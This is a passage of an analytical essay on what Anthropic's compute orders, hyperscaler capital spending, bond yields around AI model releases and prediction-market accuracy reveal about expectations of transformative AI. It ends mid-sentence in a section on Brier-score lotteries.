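In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company was not buying more computing power. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work that people do. Patel thought such AI would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so anyone who expected it soon should want the biggest data centre possible. Yet Amodei had recently been stressing that Anthropic bought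 computing power more responsibly than its competitors.

Amodei gave the geniuses a 90% chance of arriving within ten years (95% or 99% later in the interview) and roughly a 50% chance of arriving within one to three. He was less sure about revenue. He thought trillions of dollars might follow one or two years after the technology, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. Revenue could lag because large companies need legal and security approval before they adopt a product, and new drugs take time to test and manufacture. Even so, he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030.

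His caution came from a calculation. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. He could therefore order $1 trillion a year of computing power to start at the end of 2027, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

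The $800 billion case is less dire than he made it sound, as long as revenue keeps growing. The table shows how much money Anthropic would have to get from other sources if it spent all its revenue on computing and grew steadily at the stated rate.

| Growth in revenue | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Time until revenue covers the bill | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none | none |
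| Ninefold a year | $800 billion | five weeks | $10 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | ten months | $395 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | one year | $610 billion |
| Ninefold a year, then none | $800 billion | never | $1 trillion |

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, so it could presumably find $10 billion, but it would struggle to find $395 billion while missing its targets. Amodei's conclusion therefore holds even if revenue grows fivefold a year, which would be extraordinary for a company of that size.

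Patel objected that if drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, and Anthropic could employ them as AI researchers. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei also estimated that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 300 gigawatts he projected for 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

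Patel concluded that Amodei's plans would also suit somebody who thought the industry was ten years away from earning trillions, and he seems right. Suppose Amodei gave the technology a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and, if it did, gave Anthropic a 25% chance of earning $1 trillion a year within the next twelve months. He would then see about a 10% chance of being able to pay for the trillion-dollar order. A sceptic might see a 1% chance. Neither would place the order, so the fact that Anthropic didn't place it doesn't show which view Amodei holds.

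### Buying capacity before demand is known

A newspaper seller who has to order the morning's papers the night before has the same problem. Let Cu be the profit he loses for each paper he is short, and Co the money he loses on each paper left over. Let F(q) be the probability that demand will be at most q. If he has ordered q papers, one more earns him Cu with probability 1 − F(q) and costs him Co with probability F(q). He should keep adding papers until the two balance:

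Cu(1 − F(q)) = Co F(q), which gives F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

A firm that follows this rule buys enough to meet the Cu / (Cu + Co) quantile of its demand forecast. If an excess unit costs three times as much as a missing one, that quantile is the 25th percentile. The last unit is a bet that risks Co to win Cu, so in this case it is worth buying only if there is at least a 75% chance that customers will need it.

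Amodei gave stylised figures that suggest a much higher quantile. In his example, $50 billion of computing power for serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. An extra dollar of capacity would then earn $2 if customers want it and lose $1 if they don't, so the firm should buy for the 67th percentile of its demand forecast. He also said that a laboratory with too few customers can use the spare capacity for research. If that recovers half the cost, the firm should buy for the 80th percentile. But if too large an order could bankrupt the firm, an idle dollar of capacity also puts future profits at risk. If that raises the cost of the idle dollar to $6, the firm should buy for the 25th percentile.

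This makes orders hard to interpret. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 25% chance that revenue will be below $200 billion, a 67% chance that it will be below $600 billion and an 80% chance that it will be below $900 billion. She could sensibly order enough computing power for any of these three revenues, depending on how she expects to use idle chips and how close the firm is to bankruptcy. An outsider would need to know Cu and Co to work out which quantile her order represents, and firms don't publish either.

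A buyer who thinks AI is more likely to transform the economy can still place a smaller order. Suppose two executives both have a median revenue forecast of $400 billion, and both order enough to meet demand at the 25th percentile of their forecasts. One expects steady growth and puts her 25th percentile at $350 billion. The other thinks a transformation is much more likely than she does, but also that AI might disappoint its customers. He gives revenue a 20% chance of passing $2 trillion and a 25% chance of being below $100 billion, so he orders less than a third as much as she does.

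The order also depends on revenue rather than on AGI. A laboratory might build AGI and still earn little from it because competitors cut their prices.

Anthropic's revenue has grown about as fast as in Amodei's trillion-dollar scenario, which required $100 billion by the end of 2026. Revenue was at $81 billion in October and would pass $100 billion in December if growth did not slow. In February, Amodei said that Anthropic's capacity purchases would cover strong growth but not a full tenfold rise. Unless Anthropic has bought more since, it will run short. A shortage would not make the plan a mistake, because a firm that buys for its 25th-percentile forecast of demand should expect to run short three times out of four.

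Anthropic's known orders are large but far below $1 trillion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists a commitment by Anthropic for 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027. At Amodei's rough price, that would cost $50–75 billion a year once complete. Anthropic also owes Broadcom rent averaging $25 billion a year, which brings the total for the two contracts to $75–100 billion a year.

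### Building for fear of rivals

Competition can push firms away from Amodei's caution and toward buying more computing power. If customers who can't get enough leave for good, a firm that runs short loses much more than one sale. A firm that loses 3 on each unit of unused capacity (Co) and 1 on each unit it is short (Cu) buys enough to meet the 25th percentile of its demand forecast. If the permanent loss of customers raises Cu to 9, it buys for the 75th percentile of the same forecast.

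Firms may also overestimate their share of the market. If two laboratories each expect to win 70% of a $1 trillion market, and each builds enough capacity for $700 billion of revenue, together they will have 40% more capacity than either thinks the market needs. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which firms racing for a winner-take-all prize spend more in total than they would if they cooperated.

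Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some competitors hadn't written down the spreadsheet and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". He has an obvious interest in making Anthropic look prudent, but if he is right about even one large competitor, that company's orders are very weak evidence of what it expects.

### The spending totals and what they imply

Wachter and Wachter tried to infer a forecast from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The table gives their figures as of June 2026, in billions of dollars. The last column shows the rise in productivity that they calculate each firm would need to justify its spending.

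| Firm | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 | 2.0-fold |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 | 3.6-fold |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 | 2.5-fold |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 | 6.1-fold |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | 2.7-fold |

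The 2026 total is about 2.4% of US GDP, whereas telecommunications investment peaked at roughly 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the five firms also build outside the United States. Most of the 2026 figures are the companies' own forecasts. None of the five has published formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that column from contracts, leases and revenue targets.

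They assume that the last dollar each firm invests just earns its required return, with no extra profit. In their model, output is z^(2/3)K^(1/3), where K is the amount of capital and z is productivity. A firm adds capital until the output from one more dollar covers the required return r plus depreciation d:

(1/3)(z / K)^(2/3) = r + d.

The right-hand side doesn't change, so z / K can't either. A firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital must therefore believe that productivity has risen by the same factor.

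To find how much capital the firms want, Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. In 2022 the five firms spent $155 billion, which would have been just enough to maintain capital of $620 billion. Let B be the rise in productivity. From 2024 to 2027 the firms have to replace the first year's losses, expand their capital to 620B and then maintain it for three more years. In billions of dollars,

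155 + 620(B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620B = 2,452,

where the right-hand side is total spending over the four years. This gives B = 2.69.

Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion comes from the figures for 2026 and 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, B would be about 2.4, so the estimate is fairly robust to an error in the 2027 figure, which is the least certain. It is less robust to errors in the zero-profit assumption, because firms that expect large profits must believe in a bigger jump, and firms that are overbuilding may believe in a smaller one.

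Wachter and Wachter checked the effect of competition by repeating the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the only survivor. The results range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the implied jump is high for all five. But this doesn't rule out overbuilding. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, and it might plan to grow sixfold by taking business from Amazon, even if it expects no rise in productivity.

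### Inferred and assumed probabilities

Wachter and Wachter assume managers are certain that the 2.7-fold jump had already happened before 2024, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a jump is. Under their formula for a future jump, a firm would want 2.7 times as much capital if it saw either an even chance of a 4.9-fold jump next year or a 25% chance of a tenfold one. Like a venture investment, the spending is therefore evidence about probability and payoff together, but it can't separate them.

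To forecast growth, Wachter and Wachter then add possible further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030. They give each a 50% chance, which they call maximal uncertainty because a yes-or-no event is hardest to predict at even odds. They support the 50% figure by citing wide disagreement among forecasters, but they don't derive it from the investment data.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
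|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

AI adds about 26% to GDP on average across the three scenarios. If each further jump had a 10% chance instead, the average would be 8.5%, but the spending figures would be the same. The investment data therefore support only the moderate scenario. That is still a lot of growth compared with economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

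After 2030 the yearly chance of a jump falls to 4%, and this figure does come from market data. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 2.7-fold jump raises productivity by 169%, so a 4% yearly chance of one gives average growth of about 7%. But the 8% includes an assumed premium of five percentage points for the risk of owning shares. With a three-point premium, the yearly chance would be a little under 3%. The calculation also attributes all the growth to AI.

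Amodei's forecast goes further than any of the scenarios. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times their estimate of the AI sector's output at the end of 2027. Reaching it would take about three further jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario.

### When the optimism is mistaken

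Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as many were about demand for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), investors are wrong about their returns, but their spending may still change the economy permanently.

Investors in his model believe that capital earns x percentage points a year more than it really does. This raises the price of existing capital above the cost of building more, so firms build. The extra returns never appear, and investors gradually learn from this:

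x after t years = x at the start / (1 + ht),

where h measures how quickly they learn. If they start out eight points too optimistic and h is 0.25, they are still four points too optimistic after four years. If h is 1, the error has shrunk to 1.6 points.

Meanwhile, AI takes over some of people's work, and more income goes to the owners of capital. They save more as they grow richer, which eventually lowers interest rates and makes a large capital stock cheaper to own. Beyond a certain threshold, the capital stock can sustain itself even without investors' mistaken beliefs. If investors learn slowly enough for the economy to pass that threshold, share prices fall but the capital remains. If they learn too quickly, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

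AI share prices could therefore fall without the technology having failed, and investors could be wrong about their returns even if the build-out lasts. Caballero's figures are illustrations rather than estimates, so the model doesn't give a probability that the economy will pass the threshold. AI equipment also wears out quickly, unlike fibre-optic cable, which was still useful long after the companies that laid it had failed. If the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, less than a third is left after four years, so a permanently larger capital stock would need constant new investment.

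### Why expected AGI might raise interest rates

Interest rates depend on the decisions of millions of savers and borrowers who have no AI products to sell. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high if AGI is coming soon. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years or to die before then, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return.

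Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Let g be the growth she expects in her consumption over the next year, h the chance of human extinction during it, and b the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. If she lends a dollar at a real interest rate r, the repayment is worth b(1 − h)(1 + r) / (1 + g) to her today. She is indifferent when this equals 1, that is, when

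1 + r = (1 + g) / (b(1 − h)).

With a yearly discount factor (b) of 0.99, economic growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate (r) is 3%. Growth of 11% would raise the rate to 12%. With growth still at 2%, a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it from 3% to 8.5%.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues proposed using market prices to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low that year, so they concluded that investors either thought such AI was unlikely within that time or were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

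Such a forecast requires a guess about the interest rate without AI. Suppose a bond pays $1 in 30 years and AGI would make that dollar worthless to its owner. A 50% chance of AGI by then would halve the bond's price but add only about 2.3 percentage points to its yearly yield. Wachter and Wachter give the real yield on 30-year US government bonds as 2.7% in 2026. The table shows how much the implied chance of AGI depends on the yield investors would accept without it.

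| Real yield without AGI | Implied chance of AGI within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6% |
| 1.5% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 48% |

Economists disagree about the normal yield by at least this much, so the level of interest rates is weak evidence about AGI.

### How the value of money affects a price

The calculation also assumed that a dollar would be worthless after AGI. Bond prices, like bets, are subject to state-dependent utility. Let p be the chance of AGI within ten years and k the value of a dollar after AGI, relative to its value without AGI. Ignoring impatience and ordinary growth, a bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth

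pk + (1 − p).

| Chance of AGI | Value of a dollar after AGI | Price of the bond | Effect on yearly yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 76 cents | up 2.8 points |
| 30% | 0.2 | 76 cents | up 2.8 points |
| 48% | 0.5 | 76 cents | up 2.8 points |
| 30% | 1.5 | $1.15 | down 1.4 points |

An investor who thinks AGI would kill everyone might pay the same price for the bond as one who thinks it would double everybody's wealth, even if their estimates of the probability of AGI differ by a factor of two. The last row could describe somebody who expects to lose her job to AI. She would need the dollar more after AGI, so she pays extra for a safe bond, and the yield falls as AGI becomes more likely.

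The same is true of shares. Suppose a share will be worth $10 with AGI and nothing without it. Investors who put the chance of AGI at 30% but expect to be rich after it, with k at 0.2, would pay only 60 cents, as though the chance were 6%.

Economists' models differ on whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that control of AI labour will go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives. People then compete to build up wealth, and borrowers have to offer them a better return than the capital they could otherwise buy. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. A year later he published a different model, in which many households hold different assets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI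 Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe interest rates fall to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

Wachter and Wachter get a result between the two. Even if AI eventually makes up almost the whole economy, the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, because people also save more when the future is less certain. The extra return on shares rises by about three points.

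Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the argument of Chow and colleagues depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI mostly produced more of today's goods, an extra dollar would be worth less to people who already had plenty. But if it produced treatments and entertainments that nobody can buy today, people might want to save for them.

### How bond yields moved when new models came out

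Changes in interest rates may be easier to interpret than their level, because the rate that would prevail without AI should not shift much in a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026) studies US government bonds around each of 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

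Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for at least six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond with a single payment by about 1%. Yields started to drop 10 to 15 trading days before an AI model's release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases. After correcting for having tested many kinds of bond, they found a 3.9% probability of a result this extreme by chance for changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. For their preferred window of 30 days on either side, the probability was 13.2%, above the usual 5% threshold.

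They then used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters on the site predict when somebody will announce a general AI system that passes a demanding conversation test, several knowledge tests and a test of robotic skill. The median date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group, and the probability of that result by chance was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4.0% for the longer one. Any change around the second group was well within the range of chance.

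This is better evidence than the simple average, because market news unrelated to AI should not have lined up with Metaculus forecasts. The result also held after controlling for economic surprises and stock-market volatility, and no single release accounted for it. But leaving out certain sets of two or three releases made it statistically insignificant. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so a typical trading day that year was within 30 days of about four releases, which makes it hard to attribute a change to any one model.

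Even if the pattern is real, it does not show which way investors changed their minds. In Chow and colleagues' model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction. An earlier version of the study presented the results this way, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted its abstract under the answer "No". The July 2026 version concludes instead that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the prices of bonds unrelated to AI.

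The size of the change makes the first interpretation hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance adds up to 2.9 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9% in November 2022, before most of them had used a chatbot, and then become steadily less worried or hopeful as the models improved.

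The relative prices of two kinds of government bond also count against extreme outcomes as the only explanation. If money became worthless, ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless, so a change in the chance of that should move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds maturing in nine years or more rose in price relative to protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

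Other explanations allow yields to fall because AI is making faster progress:

- In Maresca's 2026 model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares. The people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they value future dollars more.
- Caballero thinks the releases made investors expect a future in which rich owners of capital save more and interest rates are lower. In his model, rates rise while firms are building and fall only later, so this fits long-term bonds better than short-term ones.
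- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, as it should have if investors had begun to think default less likely.

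None of these explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the bad news was not really bad. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the releases they had classed as good news, and by 0.5 points around the others. Most of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise further.

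## Scored forecasts compared with money at risk

Andrews and Farboodi sorted good AI news from bad using forecasts from Metaculus, where nobody stakes money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that its forecasters compete for places on yearly accuracy leaderboards and for medals and cash prizes in tournaments. Economists have often doubted that such rewards make people as careful as the risk of losing money would. To test this, researchers have to compare scored forecasts with bets on the same questions, because anyone can get a good Brier score on easy ones.

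### Markets and polls with random assignment

The largest controlled comparisons come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and asked them geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Some traded contracts in a prediction market. Others joined a prediction poll, in which each person stated a probability and received a Brier score, and an algorithm combined the forecasts.

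Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market, a poll in which they worked alone, or a poll in which they worked in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. The team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for its usual errors. One of the researchers later wrote in Scientific American that polls had cut errors by 10% to 20%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison left out the project's "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, so they can't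 explain the result.

In its third year, the project ran a cleaner test with a single group. It assigned 535 volunteers to a market covering 113 yes-or-no questions and asked them for a probability before every order. They saw the same prices when they stated their beliefs and when they traded.

This was also a rare direct check of the break-even rule. Only 16% of orders had an expected loss at the trader's own stated probability. The figure was 13% for new positions and 28% for orders that reversed existing ones, when traders may have accepted a slightly bad price to lock in a profit. In this market, where traders had no career risk to hedge and no audience to impress, trades were a fairly reliable sign of whether a trader's probability was above or below the price.

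The table compares the prices with the stated probabilities. The Brier scores in the next two tables use a scale from 0 to 2, on which a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of all stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.249 |
| Same, weighted by forecasters' past accuracy | 0.217 |
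| Same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |

The last step replaces a combined forecast p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into 84%. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their reasons together justify more than 70%, but their plain average is still 70%.

The final gap between stated probabilities and prices was small enough to be due to chance. Prices did better in the last days before a question closed, while stated probabilities did better months ahead or when few people were trading. Averaging the two beat prices alone by a statistically significant margin. Part of that gain is arithmetic, since the squared error of an average can't exceed the average of the squared errors, so the averaged forecast was bound to score 0.2185 or better.

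*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared markets and team polls again on the fourth season's 136 questions, this time with superforecasters as well as ordinary participants.

| | Ordinary crowd | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045. Using a poll instead of a market improved it by about 0.015, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison between polls and markets is weaker for superforecasters because the project did not assign them to the two formats at random.

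People who became superforecasters through their market earnings later did about as well in polls as those who qualified through Brier scores. A long trading record can therefore identify good forecasters. But among ordinary participants, rankings by earnings were less stable between seasons than rankings by Brier score, probably because one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the year. Venture investors' hit rates are also unstable, since most partners make only a few investments.

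Nobody in these experiments could lose money. The traders used play money, and active participants received a gift card that did not depend on their accuracy. The results therefore show that careful polling can match a market, but not whether real money would have improved the market's forecasts.

### Real money and play money

Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money market NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet that real-money markets were more accurate. Wolfers staked a bottle of California wine against a French one, according to Servan-Schreiber's account in Jewish World Review.

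Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on 208 American football games. They used each market's last price before noon on game day. Both markets had a Brier score of 0.219, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Giving each team a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and the average entrant in an online forecasting contest scored 0.227. The researchers entered in that contest both sets of prices, which finished sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000 entrants, as Siemroth notes.

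Players on NewsFutures, a play-money market, could not lose real money, but the richest could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money gives people more reason to do research, while play money gives more influence to better forecasters. A trader on TradeSports, where the money was real, might be rich because of an inheritance, but NewsFutures players could get rich only by predicting well, and some had 20,000 times their starting allowance.

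The tie is weaker evidence than it seems. The published margin of error on the difference is about 0.03, as large as the markets' advantage over a coin toss. That margin overstates the uncertainty, because it treats the two markets' errors as unrelated even though both covered the same games. A more serious problem is that NewsFutures players could look up bookmakers' odds, so some of the play-money market's accuracy may have come from real-money betting. Still, buying on either NewsFutures or TradeSports whenever the other's price was higher would have made a profit, which suggests that each market's prices reflected some information missing from the other's.

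There may also be little room for putting money at risk to improve football forecasts. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting and film events, and found that the markets' advantage was small.

Decker used traders' winnings on Polymarket to test whether adding money to a market improves it. Comparing large markets with small ones can't answer this, because people may prefer to trade on questions that are unusually easy or hard. Suppose two traders take opposite sides of an even bet on an election, and one also trades on New York's weather while the other trades on basketball. Whoever wins the election bet will probably spend some of the winnings on their other subject. The extra money therefore reaches weather or basketball markets by luck, regardless of how predictable they are.

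Decker found that the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. This suggests that existing traders had already corrected most of the errors they could see. The finding doesn't show what would happen if the stakes were zero. Decker also thinks it possible, even probable, that people who expect a larger market will invest in better forecasting methods. His results come from a blog post, and other researchers have not yet checked them.

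### A million questions on four sites

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues studied about a million settled questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Only Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, although Manifold experimented with cash prizes until early 2026, according to Ross Dawson's *Prediction markets*.

Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, and this held across the sites and in many of the 12 subject areas. Tabarrok (2026) quotes the abstract in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* and comments, "Can't beat that". The abstract also reports systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas. For example, in Le's data from two of the same sites, political prices were too close to 50 cents.

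Good calibration over a million questions can hide such errors. If events priced at 70% happen 80% of the time in one subject and 60% in another, with equally many questions in each, the overall rate is 70%, which matches the price exactly. An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract drops that claim and adds that the forecasts give no certainty about individual events, which seems a fairer reading.

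Decker compared markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts because even an uninformative market can be well calibrated. The markets consistently scored better, except against sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. They also scored better than ViEWS, a model of deaths in armed conflict developed at Uppsala University.

Calibration can't rank the four sites either, because their users choose different questions. The same problem affects a claim by Hypermind, a forecasting company, that its markets are as accurate as Kalshi's and Polymarket's. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error of less than one percentage point over 1,141 markets. That is a good record, but a less skilled company could have matched it by asking easier questions.

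### Markets against economists and election models

Comparisons on the same events are more informative. Crane and Strumpf (2026) report in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found Kalshi's markets predicted US inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. Part of the markets' success could be due to timing, because prices can change until shortly before the figures come out, while some economists' forecasts may be several days old.

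*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.135 on central banks' interest-rate decisions, compared with 0.159 for Polymarket. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions. Advisor Perspectives (2026) says that a deeper analysis does not entirely support his negative verdict on prediction markets. The test covered four central banks over two years. Each normally meets eight times a year, so there were at most about 64 decisions, many of which were probably never in doubt.

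Crane and Strumpf compared markets with poll-based forecasting models over the last month of the 2024 US election campaign. Kalshi supplied the trading data. The table gives average daily Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Contests | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight model | The Economist model | Bought on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national (1) | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 | $168 million |
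| Presidency, by state or district (56) | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 | $48 million |
| Senate (19) | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 | $10 million |
| House districts (24) | 0.241 | 0.192 | none | $0.24 million |

The national result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single event. Kalshi's average price for Donald Trump was about 57 cents, while the two models put his chances at roughly 50%, so his victory favours Kalshi by only 1.14 to 1. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored worse than the models, at about 0.33 against 0.25. The 30 daily scores add hardly any evidence, because they all depend on the same outcome.

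Crane and Strumpf also calculate that someone who used The Economist's model to trade against Kalshi's prices every day would have lost their whole stake on the national race. That loss comes from the same Trump victory, so it is not separate evidence either. The seven battleground states are not independent tests, since Trump won them all. In the Senate races, where the results were more varied, Kalshi did only slightly better than FiveThirtyEight.

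*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* identifies another problem with daily Brier scores, which is that a model's score improves when its errors happen to favour the eventual winner. Nate Silver's model moved towards Trump for two weeks after the Democratic convention because it adjusted for a temporary rise in Harris's polls that never appeared. It then moved back. An average score that included those weeks would have counted this error in the model's favour.

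The trading records provide more evidence about money at risk than the scores do. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. But people with more than 100 trades did 93% of the trading, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. This suggests that the people who risked the most were not simply backing the candidate they liked.

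Party loyalty mattered more on PredictIt, an exchange that limited each stake to $850. In 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. The smaller stakes may explain the difference between the two exchanges, although the data come from different elections and use different measures of political loyalty.

### Where markets lost

Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared forecasts from 16 weekly Polymarket contracts on US flu hospitalisations with those from FluSight, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that combines many research groups' models. Polymarket did better than only about a fifth of the individual models. The best mixture of the market and FluSight's combined forecast, judged by Brier score, gave the market no weight.

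Polymarket's forecasts of monthly measles cases scored worse than those of a statistical model that used only past case counts, even though traders could see the same counts as well as any news. The measles results cover only four months, so they are weaker evidence than the flu results.

Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favoured the market because its later prices could include newer information. But they averaged over each contract's whole life, so early prices counted as much as later ones. If trading opened before the rival forecasts came out, those early prices could have made the market look less accurate.

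Some of the errors are hard to excuse. A running total of hospitalisations can't fall, yet traders in the first flu market gave a 7.8% probability to totals below the one already reported. Correcting this mistake would have earned a trader very little. Selling 1,000 of every impossible contract would have brought in about $78, and only if there were enough buyers. Trading in a typical flu market totalled $15,000 to $25,000.

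Markets lost most clearly on flu, measles and House districts, where contracts were thinly traded and their rivals had good statistical models. In the controlled experiments, prices also did relatively badly when a question had months to run. Markets did best on presidential elections and economic statistics, which attract well-informed traders and steady news. Money may be a sign of that attention rather than the cause of accuracy, which would fit Decker's finding that extra money changed nothing. Contracts on AGI resemble the markets that did badly, since they are thinly traded and have years to run.

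### When a proper score still distorts the answer

Polls have their own problems, including with rules designed to reward honesty. Researchers often pay participants with a lottery based on the Brier score. Someone who reports r has a chance of winning the prize equal to

1 − (r − outcome)².

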